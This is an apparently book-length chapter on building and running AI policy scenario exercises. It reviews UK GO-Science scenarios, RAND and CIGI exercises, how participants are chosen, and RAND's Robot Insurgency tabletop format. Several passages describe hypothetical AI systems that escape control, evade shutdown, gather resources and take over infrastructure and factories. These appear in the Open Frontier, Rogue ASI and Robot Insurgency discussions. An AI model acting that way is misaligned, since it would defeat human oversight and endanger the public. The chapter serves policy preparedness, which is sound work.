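Pairing scenarios with the same capability was a good idea. If a retraining program works in Augmented Growth and fails in Transformation Economy, better AI can't be the cause. The actual cause is harder to identify because the two scenarios have different scores on all five other uncertainties. A full set of combinations could isolate it, but six uncertainties with five possible scores each would give 15,625 scenarios. An organizer could instead test one uncertainty by writing an extra version of Augmented Growth in which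 only the number of leading AI companies changes.

Four of the five scenarios are reworked versions of earlier ones. The authors added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It replaced a scenario about powerful but unpredictable open models, whose themes they moved into Take-Off. They also raised the adoption score in the story that became Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became as widespread as the story described.

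Both sets leave out new action by the UK government. If a story included a new AI regulator, officials could not use it to find out what difference the regulator would make. The GO-Science team acknowledged that a government which does nothing until 2030 is implausible, and that this assumption made every scenario in the first set challenging. It also avoided largely benign scenarios, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require policy intervention.

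The new set is more hopeful, but Augmented Growth seems to partly break the rule. Its safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that the UK belongs to, so British officials would presumably have helped to negotiate them. Anyone testing a British proposal for international standards should first remove that agreement from the scenario, or the proposal will appear to succeed before anyone has adopted it.

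Open Frontier also does not fully explain how some of its AI systems escape control, gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable, given that they are poor at open-ended tasks and occasionally need human help. This might be possible because they outperform experts at cybersecurity. But a team using the scenario to plan for runaway models should work out how the systems manage without help, because cutting off that help may be the best way to stop them.

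GO-Science recommends three kinds of exercise. Officials can work backward from a future they want (backcasting). They can stress-test a policy against all five scenarios, asking who gains, who loses and what they would have to change. They can also add a shock to a scenario: a policy that should work fails, a trend that should continue stops, or something unexpected happens. For any of these exercises, GO-Science encourages departments to write their own versions of the scenarios by asking what each world would mean for their area.

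The health department assumed that AI would be highly capable and turned the other uncertainties into questions about health care, such as whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. It kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This made the set more relevant, but dropping the two slower scenarios made it easier to miss flaws in a plan. For example, a plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will read the scans could pass in all three remaining scenarios. It might fail badly in Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, where public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care.

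### Varying causes or outcomes

Pavel and colleagues, writing for RAND, wanted to show policymakers how AGI could change the balance of power between countries. They combined two questions: how centralized AGI development is, and who gains from it.

| Outcome | Several developers in a close race | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
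| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

They tested and revised their drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may have drawn too much attention to technical factors.

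The table quickly shows readers what is at stake, but it is less suited to testing policies because one of its two questions fixes the result. In the first scenario, the United States and its allies restrict their adversaries' access to advanced chips and widen their lead. An official can't use that scenario to find out whether chip restrictions work, because their success is part of the premise.

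The assumptions listed after the story are more useful for this purpose. The story assumes, among other things, that the United States stays ahead in research and talent, that its allies keep cooperating on chips, that developers can control AGI, and that a technical lead brings geopolitical power. Pavel and colleagues consider the last assumption unclear because a country that follows closely behind might gain much the same benefits. An organizer could remove the ending, assume that the allies stop cooperating, and ask what the restrictions would then achieve.

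Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe an exercise that varied only causes. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organizers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for who leads (many developers, a few or one). That gave 30 scenarios, from which they chose five.

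In AI Stall, progress nearly stops, but people keep finding uses for the AI they have. In Precarious Precipice, people can mostly control advanced AI, which may be one breakthrough away from AGI. The other three scenarios involve ASI: two or more controllable systems in Hypercompetition, a single one in Hyperpower, and at least one that nobody can control in Rogue ASI. The organizers left out an AGI scenario because they expected AGI to lead to ASI almost immediately. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control ASI, but they included controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This was sensible because it let participants see that war or tyranny could follow even if the control problem were solved.

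The British and Canadian sets have opposite gaps. No Canadian scenario centers on weaker AI that people can't control, although Precarious Precipice mentions the risk. The British set covers that case in Open Frontier but has no AI that is both superhuman and under control, because Take-Off scores highest for capability and lowest for security. The British set would therefore barely test a policy to stop one company from seizing power with an obedient ASI. Organizers can find such gaps by drawing a grid for each pair of uncertainties and looking for empty squares.

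### Length, date and severity

A long, detailed story such as *AI 2027* makes it easier to check causes and motives, because gaps show when events have to follow one another month by month. The detail also makes the story less likely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is about 11 percent. Readers may still overestimate its likelihood because it is vivid. They may also anchor on it and judge other possibilities by how far they depart from it, an effect that a later section examines. Several short stories reduce anchoring but can hide weak links. A good compromise is to write a paragraph for every scenario, test the policy on all of them, and then expand the one or two in which it does worst.

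The scenarios' date should depend on how long the policy takes to work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose 2030 but say 2027 or 2035 would do as well, since moving the date only changes how likely each level of AI is. That is true of the technology, but a law that takes two years to pass could be in force by 2030 and not by 2027, so a test of the law could give different results. A near date helps participants find practical faults, because they know who holds which job and what the current rules say. A distant date lets them consider building new institutions, but they have to guess more about the world around them.

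Scenarios set in a particular year can also become outdated quickly. In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI does tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If METR's trend continued at either of the rates given earlier, models would be able to do tasks of that length in 2027 or 2028, though only tasks with checkable answers. GO-Science's version of continued progress may therefore already be somewhat slow. An organizer using the set in 2027 might set those two scenarios a year or two earlier.

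Many authors prefer severe scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments neglect them, and that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would be too large to ignore. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has no business-as-usual scenario because even widespread use of existing AI could transform work and culture. These are good reasons to include severe scenarios, but a severe scenario can leave participants with nothing to decide. By the later stages of the Rogue ASI scenario, it is most likely too late to stop the system. The session should start earlier, perhaps when a developer sees the first ambiguous warning signs and must choose whether to shut down its most valuable product.

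A set also needs a moderate scenario, because a policy stays in force in years when no disaster happens. A rule that lets officials switch off data centers on suspicion might look wise in Take-Off. In Slow Burn, the same officials might switch off a hospital's computers over a false alarm, and Parliament might repeal the rule before it was needed.

### Signs of a bad set

A set of scenarios fails if everyone treats one of them as the forecast. This can easily happen with three scenarios for slow, medium and fast progress, because people take the middle one as the prediction and pay little attention to the others. GO-Science reduces this risk by putting two scenarios in its middle trajectory, with very different results for workers. An organizer can check for the problem by asking participants before the session to write down privately which scenario they expect. If nearly all choose the same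 one, the organizer could split it into two versions with different outcomes, or start the session with a different scenario.

A scenario's title can give too much away. Readers of Authoritarian Advantage, for example, know who wins before they start. The British team renamed "AI Wild West" to Open Frontier and "AI Disappoints" to Slow Burn, which makes it harder to guess which futures they dislike.

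If the competing policies rank in the same order in every scenario of a trial run, either the decision is easy or the scenarios vary things that don't affect it. A trial run in which the sponsor's favorite policy always succeeds is more suspicious. The organizer can then ask an opponent of that policy to write a plausible scenario in which it fails. If that scenario depends on something missing from the original list of uncertainties, such as a forged shutdown order, the organizer should add that uncertainty and rebuild the set.

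## Choosing participants, and what the choice does to legitimacy

Two groups can reach different findings from the same scenario. Lawyers testing the shutdown order would probably look for gaps in the official's powers. Cloud engineers might take those powers for granted and point out that nobody can tell which of the provider's machines are running the model. The choice of participants also affects whether outsiders accept the findings, since they will want to know who took part.

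### Four reasons to invite someone

An organizer might invite people for their knowledge, their authority to act, their exposure to the consequences or their independence. For the shutdown order, an engineer at the cloud provider knows how long it takes to suspend an account. The official who would sign the order and the provider's chief executive both have authority. A hospital manager whose patient records are stored on the same machines would be affected by the shutdown. A retired auditor who has never worked for the government or an AI company is independent, with nothing to gain from the plan looking good or bad.

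Each kind of participant prevents a different failure. Without people who know the systems, a group has to guess at facts. If nobody present has authority, no one may act on good findings. A group may easily agree to cut off a hospital if no one from the hospital is there. And if everyone works for the sponsor, they may be reluctant to say its plan is bad.

These reasons often favor different people. Smith and colleagues report that many participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, which were about a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents, noted that AI talent is mostly in the private sector. So the person best able to explain how a frontier model might escape probably works for a company that would lose money under stricter rules. A former employee is freer to speak but may still own shares in the company, and inside knowledge of AI systems can go out of date within months.

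A minister who hears a finding firsthand is more likely to act on it, but a junior official may not want to tell the minister that a plan doesn't work. One solution is to let junior staff find the faults in the first half of the exercise and have the minister join for the second.

Officials also hold only part of the authority. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, used published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises to work out what businesses and civil society groups could do about AI risks. Cloud providers can set up formal routes for escalating problems, insurers and large customers can demand safety measures, and employers and unions can plan for job losses. If only officials take part in an exercise, they can do little more than guess at these responses.

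People who could be harmed most by a decision often have the least say in it. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, consider it plausible that AI's benefits and harms will be very unequally distributed without major institutional reform. They want ways of making decisions about AI that everyone will view as legitimate. This will be hard to achieve if organizers of scenario exercises keep leaving out the people with the most to lose.

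Inviting everyone isn't a solution either, because each person would have too little time to speak. RAND's exercises have 10 to 16 participants and last two hours. With 14 participants, each has an average of less than nine minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for briefings.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers who study how science influences environmental policy have useful terms for what different participants contribute. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed if they make information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Many later authors say "relevant" instead of "salient". *Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness as a Heuristic for Local-Parallel Scenarios* (2021), a paper based partly on climate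 planning in New Zealand, recommends definitions that also suit AI exercises. Research is relevant if it is important and useful to the problem. It is credible if its findings are robust and its sources dependable. It is legitimate if people see the process as fair and ethical, which includes genuinely considering diverse participants, values and interests.

An exercise can have two of these qualities and lack the third. Suppose economists, payment engineers and a finance ministry official test the unemployment scheme described earlier. Their findings may be credible and relevant, but unions could reject them because nobody who might need the payments took part. If the unions held their own exercise and got the payment rules wrong, the ministry could dismiss the results as not credible. A careful academic exercise that included everyone affected would be irrelevant if it ended a month after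 the legislature voted.

Knowledgeable participants mostly add credibility, and those with authority add relevance. Exposed and independent participants add legitimacy, although independence also helps credibility. A review by the European Environment Agency concludes that involving stakeholders and policymakers directly in scenario development makes the results more valid and credible. But involving more people takes time. The New Zealand paper describes a trade-off between answering quickly, which makes the work more relevant, and taking longer to check quality or build consensus. This trade-off is particularly hard in AI policy, because a year of consultation could produce a well-supported plan for models that are no longer in use.

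Political scientists also distinguish between sources of legitimacy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third source to two that Fritz Scharpf had described. Scharpf's two are input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in politics and being represented there, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for them. The third, throughput legitimacy, comes from what happens in between: whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let the public see what they are doing, and consult organized groups.

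A tabletop exercise has little input legitimacy of its own. Nobody elected its 14 participants, and a nurse whom the organizer knows does not represent nurses. A union official whom the nurses elected has a better claim to represent them. The exercise mostly can't earn output legitimacy until a real crisis, though finding a fault that anyone can verify, such as a missing deputy, provides some immediately. Procedure is the source of legitimacy that the organizer controls most. It can't make up for missing people or bad results, but everything else can be discredited if it is unfair. If readers learned that a sponsor had deleted one finding, they would have good reason to doubt the others.

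In Schmidt's account of the European Union, the EU's own institutions mainly supply effective policies and consultation, while most of the voting and representation happens within the member states. This suggests a sensible role for an exercise, which can find faults through a fair procedure and leave the choice of policy to an elected body. Officials misuse an exercise when they cite it as a substitute for that choice, for example by telling a legislature that "stakeholders have already agreed" to the shutdown power.

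### What RAND's four groups can show

Smith and colleagues list the participants in each of their four exercises. "Principals" are people who have held very senior posts, such as deputy secretary of a department.

| Participants | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
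| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but only one person in the third did. Nine junior analysts in the third group helped play the president's most senior security advisers.

The points on which all four groups agreed are the most useful evidence. In every exercise, participants debated who was behind the attack, wanted to know whether they could shut down only the riskiest systems, and considered international cooperation, including with China, vital once they learned that AI agents were responsible. Both the junior analysts and the officials raised these points, so seeing them probably doesn't require experience of high office. But the organizers had asked every group to consider who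 was responsible, so it is unsurprising that they all did. Comparing the groups also can't reveal a blind spot that all four share.

The differences are harder to interpret. Two groups discussed how the public would react. Only one pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that responders would need. The published findings don't show whether this important point came from the 11 people with government experience or from the junior analysts. Even if it came from the officials, that would be weak evidence that their experience mattered, because a point raised by luck in one of four groups has a one-in-four chance of coming up in theirs.

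The groups also had slightly different tasks and scenarios. Concerns about civil rights came up in two exercises that used backcasting from the attack to possible precautions. RAND uses backcasting in only some of its runs, so the task may explain the concerns better than the choice of participants does. The team made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is a good way to improve an exercise but makes the groups harder to compare.

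The team began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added agencies with national security responsibilities, and then followed recommendations from invitees and from RAND's own AI experts. It lists the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence community as sources of participants. That list omits the Department of Homeland Security, although participants relied on the department's list of critical infrastructure when they had to decide what to protect. The table of participants also has no category for power companies, robot makers or city governments. Two groups disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defense, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A police chief and a power plant manager could have told them a lot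 about what would happen in practice.

An organizer who wants to know whether officials and analysts think differently should keep the scenario and procedure fixed and run several groups of each. Suppose three groups of officials and three of analysts play, and exactly three of the six raise the problem of compromised networks. If background makes no difference, the chance that those three are the officials' groups is only 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three groups from six. But with 20 such issues to compare, the organizer should expect about one to split this way by luck, so it is better to write down a few expected differences before the first session than to look for patterns afterward.

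### When the scenario changes too

Participants' prior beliefs can strongly influence their advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and a US company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China.

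An organizer could therefore get either recommendation by inviting more people from one side. To guard against this, the organizer could ask participants for their views privately before the session and then report each camp's recommendations separately. Predd and colleagues link the advice to people's beliefs, not their jobs, so their findings don't show whether, say, military officers and academics would respond differently.

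RAND has also run other scenarios with other kinds of participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises about AI-designed viruses. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers exercises about economic disruption that included leaders from business and civil society.

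| Scenario | Exercises | Participants | Issues that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Current and former officials, analysts | Who attacked, what to shut down, backups for essential services |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | Whether to restrict AI models or focus on dangerous groups, early warning of outbreaks |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Former officials, business and civil society leaders, AI policy experts and researchers from the US, Europe and Asia | Mass job losses, shrinking tax revenue, the power of AI companies |

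Shrinking tax revenue stands out only in the economic exercises, and early warning of outbreaks only in the biological ones. The scenarios probably account for most of this difference, since few people would discuss income tax in the first week of a pandemic. It shouldn't be read as showing that business leaders care more about taxes and officials more about outbreaks.

The contrast in how participants saw AI companies is more interesting. In Two Moonshots, they often wanted to help the companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to government data. In the economic exercises, they repeatedly worried that a few companies could resist oversight and become as powerful as governments. Perhaps people from civil society trust AI companies less, but the scenario may also explain the difference. Two Moonshots presents a race with China and a US company asking for help, which makes helping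 the company seem natural.

A more informative similarity across the reports is that in the cyberattack, Two Moonshots and economic exercises, participants or the RAND authors wanted the government to be better at analyzing advanced AI, which would make it less dependent on what companies choose to tell it. Different people reached this view in very different circumstances. Still, RAND wrote all the scenarios and looked for missing capabilities in each, so it was always likely to find some.

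The European evidence is hard to use in this comparison. RAND combined 17 exercises that took place in Europe or had European scenarios, so Americans playing a European energy crisis would count, as would Europeans playing an American one. Another RAND report combines 26 exercises across five scenarios, one set on the Korean Peninsula. Its dates overlap with those of the economic report, and both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so adding their totals may count some exercises twice.

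Girven, who works on the program at RAND, had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by late 2025. Girven hopes the runs will show where experts agree and where their intuitions differ. That seems achievable if RAND has different groups play the same scenarios. For example, groups of officials, business leaders and civil society leaders could each play both the cyberattack and the economic crisis. If only the business and civil society groups worried about the power of AI companies, and did so in both scenarios, their background would be the likely reason. If every group worried about it, but only in the economic crisis, the likely reason would be the scenario.

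A workshop in July 2026 came closer to this design. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 people considered two versions of 2030, one in which AI disrupts work gradually and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones are created. Some discussions covered the United States and others the rest of the world. The US participants generally made training a priority in both futures. The global participants were more likely to see training as a response to slow change, and preferred public investment and social protection if change was fast. The scenarios can't explain this difference, because both groups used the same ones. But the groups were discussing different places, so they may have disagreed less about training than about what poorer countries can afford.

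### When the public writes or judges the scenarios

None of these exercises shows what the wider public expects from AI, but larger written studies can help. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and the writers then explained why its effects mattered to them. The researchers disabled pasting to discourage the use of ChatGPT and offered a $2 bonus for the best 10% of stories.

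The effects people anticipated varied with their demographics and their attitudes to AI. Their stories also included many effects that few people mentioned but that might matter a lot to particular groups. A panel of a dozen people would probably have missed some of these. According to research cited in the study, developers tend to be too optimistic about their own AI systems, which is another reason not to leave the job of anticipating effects to them.

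An open invitation will tend to attract people who expect to benefit from AI. Kieslich and colleagues cite surveys in which men, younger people, and those with more education or income were more positive about AI. The groups that AI might harm most, such as people on low incomes and ethnic minorities, were the least likely to engage with it.

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) asked laypeople who should do what about harm from generative AI in the news. Each participant read three scenarios and wrote four proposals for each. The study covered ten types of harm and collected an average of 48 proposals per type, which implies about 40 participants. The researchers merged duplicate proposals and removed those that were not policies, leaving 228. A second group of laypeople then rated how much they agreed with the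 proposals and how urgent the proposals were. A language model turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, and an expert on the team checked them.

The laypeople had less control over the results than this might suggest. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and one of the researchers replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that policy seemed more likely to affect. One of the harms removed was changing job roles. Unemployment stayed on the list, but a participant who expected journalists to keep their jobs and spend their days correcting AI's mistakes had no obvious place to say so. The researchers had practical reasons for these choices, and say they want to inform policymakers, not replace them. The study is good evidence of what some people would like done about harms that experts selected, but much weaker evidence of which harms people would have selected themselves.

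### Samples, sponsors and secrecy

Most organizers invite people they know or can easily reach, as RAND did when it followed up its invitees' recommendations. A group like this can't show how common an opinion is. Even if an organizer had drawn 12 officials at random and eight had favored the shutdown power, the share of all officials who favored it could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 90 percent. Reporting that "two-thirds of officials" supported something in an exercise is therefore misleading.

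Sampling matters less for finding faults, because one person who knows about a fault is enough to reveal it. Suppose one in ten of the people an organizer might invite knows that the hospital's backup computers don't work. The chance that a random group of 12 includes someone who knows is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent. With four groups it is over 99 percent. But if only hospital technicians know, and the organizer never invites technicians, the chance is zero no matter how many groups play. After a few sessions, it makes more sense to invite people from a new profession than to hold another session with the same kinds of people.

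Sponsors may have an interest in the outcome too. Donors to RAND's center for the geopolitics of AGI include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings, but money can still affect which scenarios people play. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasize loss of control because the risk could be very large, though they accept that it is unclear how it would arise. A critic more worried about unemployment might ask who pays for exercises on that. RAND paid for Smith and colleagues' exercise from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts.

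This objection applies much more strongly to some findings than to others. Critics can check whether the United States has a plan for tracking down compromised computers, no matter who paid for the exercise. They should be more skeptical if a sponsor uses the exercise to argue that loss of control deserves more money than unemployment, because an exercise about only one of the two can't support that comparison.

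Companies may also use their place in an exercise to weaken rules that would apply to them. About a third of the participants in the Partnership on AI workshop were affiliated with industry, including frontier developers, and most of the rest with unions or civil society groups. In the global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use while their effects are reviewed. They argued that it was better to deal with the risks before deployment. This is reasonable, but it would also suit a company with agents on the market. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell who raised the objection.

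Publishing votes by sector would be a better solution than leaving the companies out, because the companies know the most about how to pause an agent and what might break. Partnership on AI argues that recommendations have to come from both the people who build AI and those who represent workers. Suppose 28 of the 46 participants had supported a proposal and 15 of the 46 came from industry. The 28 supporters could all have come from outside industry, or they could have included all 15 industry participants and only 13 of the 31 others. A count by sector would distinguish these cases without identifying anyone, provided the organizers told participants about it beforehand. If the vote is about a rule for the companies, they could answer questions but not vote.

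Organizers who respond to such criticism by adding one union official to a room of security experts may only make the participant list look better. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies, draws on a scale with four levels of participation: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the project. A union official who arrives after the organizer has fixed the scenario, the policy and the questions is only being consulted, the lowest level.

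In New Zealand, a founding treaty frames relations between the Māori and the Crown. *Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness* says that local consultation there must involve Māori tribes or clans as equal partners, and that treating them as an optional extra greatly reduces the chance of a legitimate result. Such a treaty rarely applies to AI exercises, but an organizer can still ask affected groups to choose their own representatives and to help write the scenario. Several representatives are better than one, because a lone dissenter is easy to ignore. Language and access to technology can also be barriers to taking part, according to i2Insights' *Participatory scenario planning*, and people who lose a day's wages to attend will need payment.

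Organizers need some secrecy to get honest answers. Officials won't discuss weaknesses in the power grid if their names will appear next to their comments, and a public list of those weaknesses would help attackers. But a sponsor could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Much of what readers need to judge the process isn't sensitive. RAND, for example, publishes the number of people from each category in each group. For the sensitive material, the organizer could let an outsider with a security clearance read the full record and state publicly whether the published version is fair.

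### Matching the group to the purpose

Different purposes call for different groups, and each kind of group leaves some questions open.

| Purpose | Whom to invite | What the exercise can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Find practical faults in a plan | People who would carry out each step, people who depend on the systems involved, and an independent skeptic | Whether the plan is worth its cost |
| Rehearse a response | The actual officeholders, their deputies and the companies they would have to call | Whether the response is fair |
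| Map the harms people expect | A large, varied group working separately, with extra effort to recruit those most at risk | How likely the harms are |
| Discuss a policy with winners and losers | Representatives chosen by the affected groups, with companies answering questions | Which policy to adopt, which is for an elected body to decide |
| Learn whether background affects results | Several groups of each kind, with the same scenario and procedure | What the wider population thinks |

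The shutdown order would probably need two exercises. In the first, cloud engineers, duty officers, the official's deputy and a hospital technician could look for practical faults in it. In the second, hospitals, patients' groups and small businesses that rent the provider's machines could discuss who should bear the harm from a shutdown. In a single session, the patients' representatives would have to wait while the engineers argued about account suspensions.

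The report on the first exercise could include a statement like this invented one:

> The interior ministry paid for this exercise and chose the policy to test. A university team wrote the scenario and selected the participants. It invited 31 people, and 13 came: four cloud engineers, three officials, two employees of an AI developer, two hospital technicians, a lawyer and a retired auditor. The ministry suggested both technicians. All three foreign cloud providers declined. Only the technicians raised the problem with the backup computers. A language model summarized the notes, and two team members checked the summary against them. The ministry read a draft and asked for two changes, which the appendix describes. The lawyer disagrees with the third recommendation. Taking part does not imply endorsement.

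The refusals matter because half of the shutdown scenarios place the model on foreign machines, and nobody present could say how a foreign provider would respond to the order. The remark about the technicians shows that a group without them might have missed the problem. RAND's economic report discloses that an internal AI tool synthesized the notes and that people then reviewed the results. This disclosure is useful because a summary can easily drop a point that only one person made. The last sentence of the statement follows the American Foreign Policy Council's *Reacting to Major Space Events on the Moon and in Cislunar Space* (2024), which says that participants do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Such a disclaimer protects participants, but it also means that a sponsor shouldn't use their names as evidence of support.

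## Running a tabletop exercise

A real crisis can last for months, and senior officials can rarely spare more than an afternoon, so an organizer has to choose a few decisions for participants to work through. RAND's "Day After AGI" format is a good starting point because it is short and needs little more than a room, a facilitator, an expert and a notetaker.

### RAND's two-hour format

Smith and colleagues describe the procedure. Ten to 16 participants meet for two hours and don't have to prepare. In many runs they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who calls the meeting. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the session goes as follows:

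1. An expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis, then answers questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of goals, options and consequences. The group considers courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared and agrees on advice for the president.
3. The expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the group gives new advice.
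4. The facilitator asks participants what they now think of their first decisions.
5. In some runs, the group discusses what people could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.
6. Afterward, RAND analysts who watched the sessions compare notes from several runs. They look for the judgments on which the advice depended, the capabilities that participants lacked, and the response plans ("playbooks") that they needed.

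An organizer testing the shutdown order might allow 10 minutes for the rules, 10 for the first briefing, 35 for the first discussion, 10 for the second briefing, 30 for the second discussion, 10 for looking back and 15 for earlier precautions. The two main discussions would take 65 minutes, which gives each of 14 participants less than five minutes to speak, so the facilitator will have to interrupt people.

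CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, spreads a workshop over two afternoons in its *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2023). Introductions and an icebreaker take up the first 90 minutes. Participants then spend over two hours adding detail to their scenario and choosing strategies before stress-testing starts on the second day. This slower pace suits a group that has no policy to test yet. CISA also has the lead facilitator go through the agenda and scenarios with the staff beforehand. That is worth doing even for a two-hour session, because the expert and the facilitator should give the same answers to questions about the scenario, such as whether the phones still work.

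RAND tells participants to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today, unless the scenario says otherwise. This assumption saves a lot of explanation, but it is becoming harder to justify for AI. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, models' time horizons would grow about 10-fold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. The expert should therefore say which of AI's present limits still apply in the scenario.

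### Robot Insurgency

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a massive cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. US intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but the government can't tell who is responsible. Participants have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

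All four groups that played the scenario tried to identify the culprit, because the best response to one would rule out the best response to another:

| Suspected culprit | Response that participants favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
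| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on network security. Participants therefore wanted the government to get much faster at tracing AI-enabled attacks. Uncertainty about who was behind the attacks was a reason to wait, but participants also worried that more were coming, which made them favor immediate, aggressive and disruptive measures.

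A president might have to choose between mobilizing against China and cooperating with it before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose mobilizing when AI agents were responsible would cause four times as much regret as cooperating when China was responsible. If *p* is the chance that China was responsible, the expected regret is 4(1 − *p*) for mobilizing and *p* for cooperating, so mobilizing is better only if *p* is above 80 percent. The figure of four is made up, but a facilitator could ask participants for their own. This would show how sure they need to be before mobilizing, which is more useful than a general call for better attribution.

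Participants also looked for actions that would be right no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They called these no-regret options, but the label clearly fits only the planning, which harms nobody until someone uses the plan. Isolating a data center could cut off a hospital, and if the data center turned out not to be compromised, the government itself would have caused the harm. Participants seem to have recognized this, since they asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

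The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate. A group that had advised confronting China would now need China's help, so it is useful to look back at the first decisions.

Every group wanted to attack the agents, but participants didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Across the four runs, participants identified seven capabilities that the government lacked or needed to improve:

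- shutting down selected machines, with help from the companies that make and operate them, including foreign ones
- analyzing an unfamiliar AI system quickly, including who owns it and whether the attack was an accident
- deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis
- counterattacking against the agents
- communicating without the compromised networks
- switching essential services such as finance, food and health care to backup systems
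- talking to China through a back channel set up in advance

They also wanted playbooks for informing the public, organizing international cooperation, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing to develop AI for cyberdefense during an attack, and deciding what force to use against an AI agent.

This list is a useful record of what participants asked for, but it doesn't show which requests are worth funding. The back channel would be cheap and could help no matter who was responsible. A way to counterattack could be very expensive, and whether it worked would depend on how the real agents operated. To address part of this problem, Smith and colleagues plan to give participants in future runs some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, and see whether they help. They may also ask participants to criticize an already drafted playbook. This should be more informative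 than another wish list, because people in a simulated emergency can ask for anything without paying for it.

### Other stories in the same format

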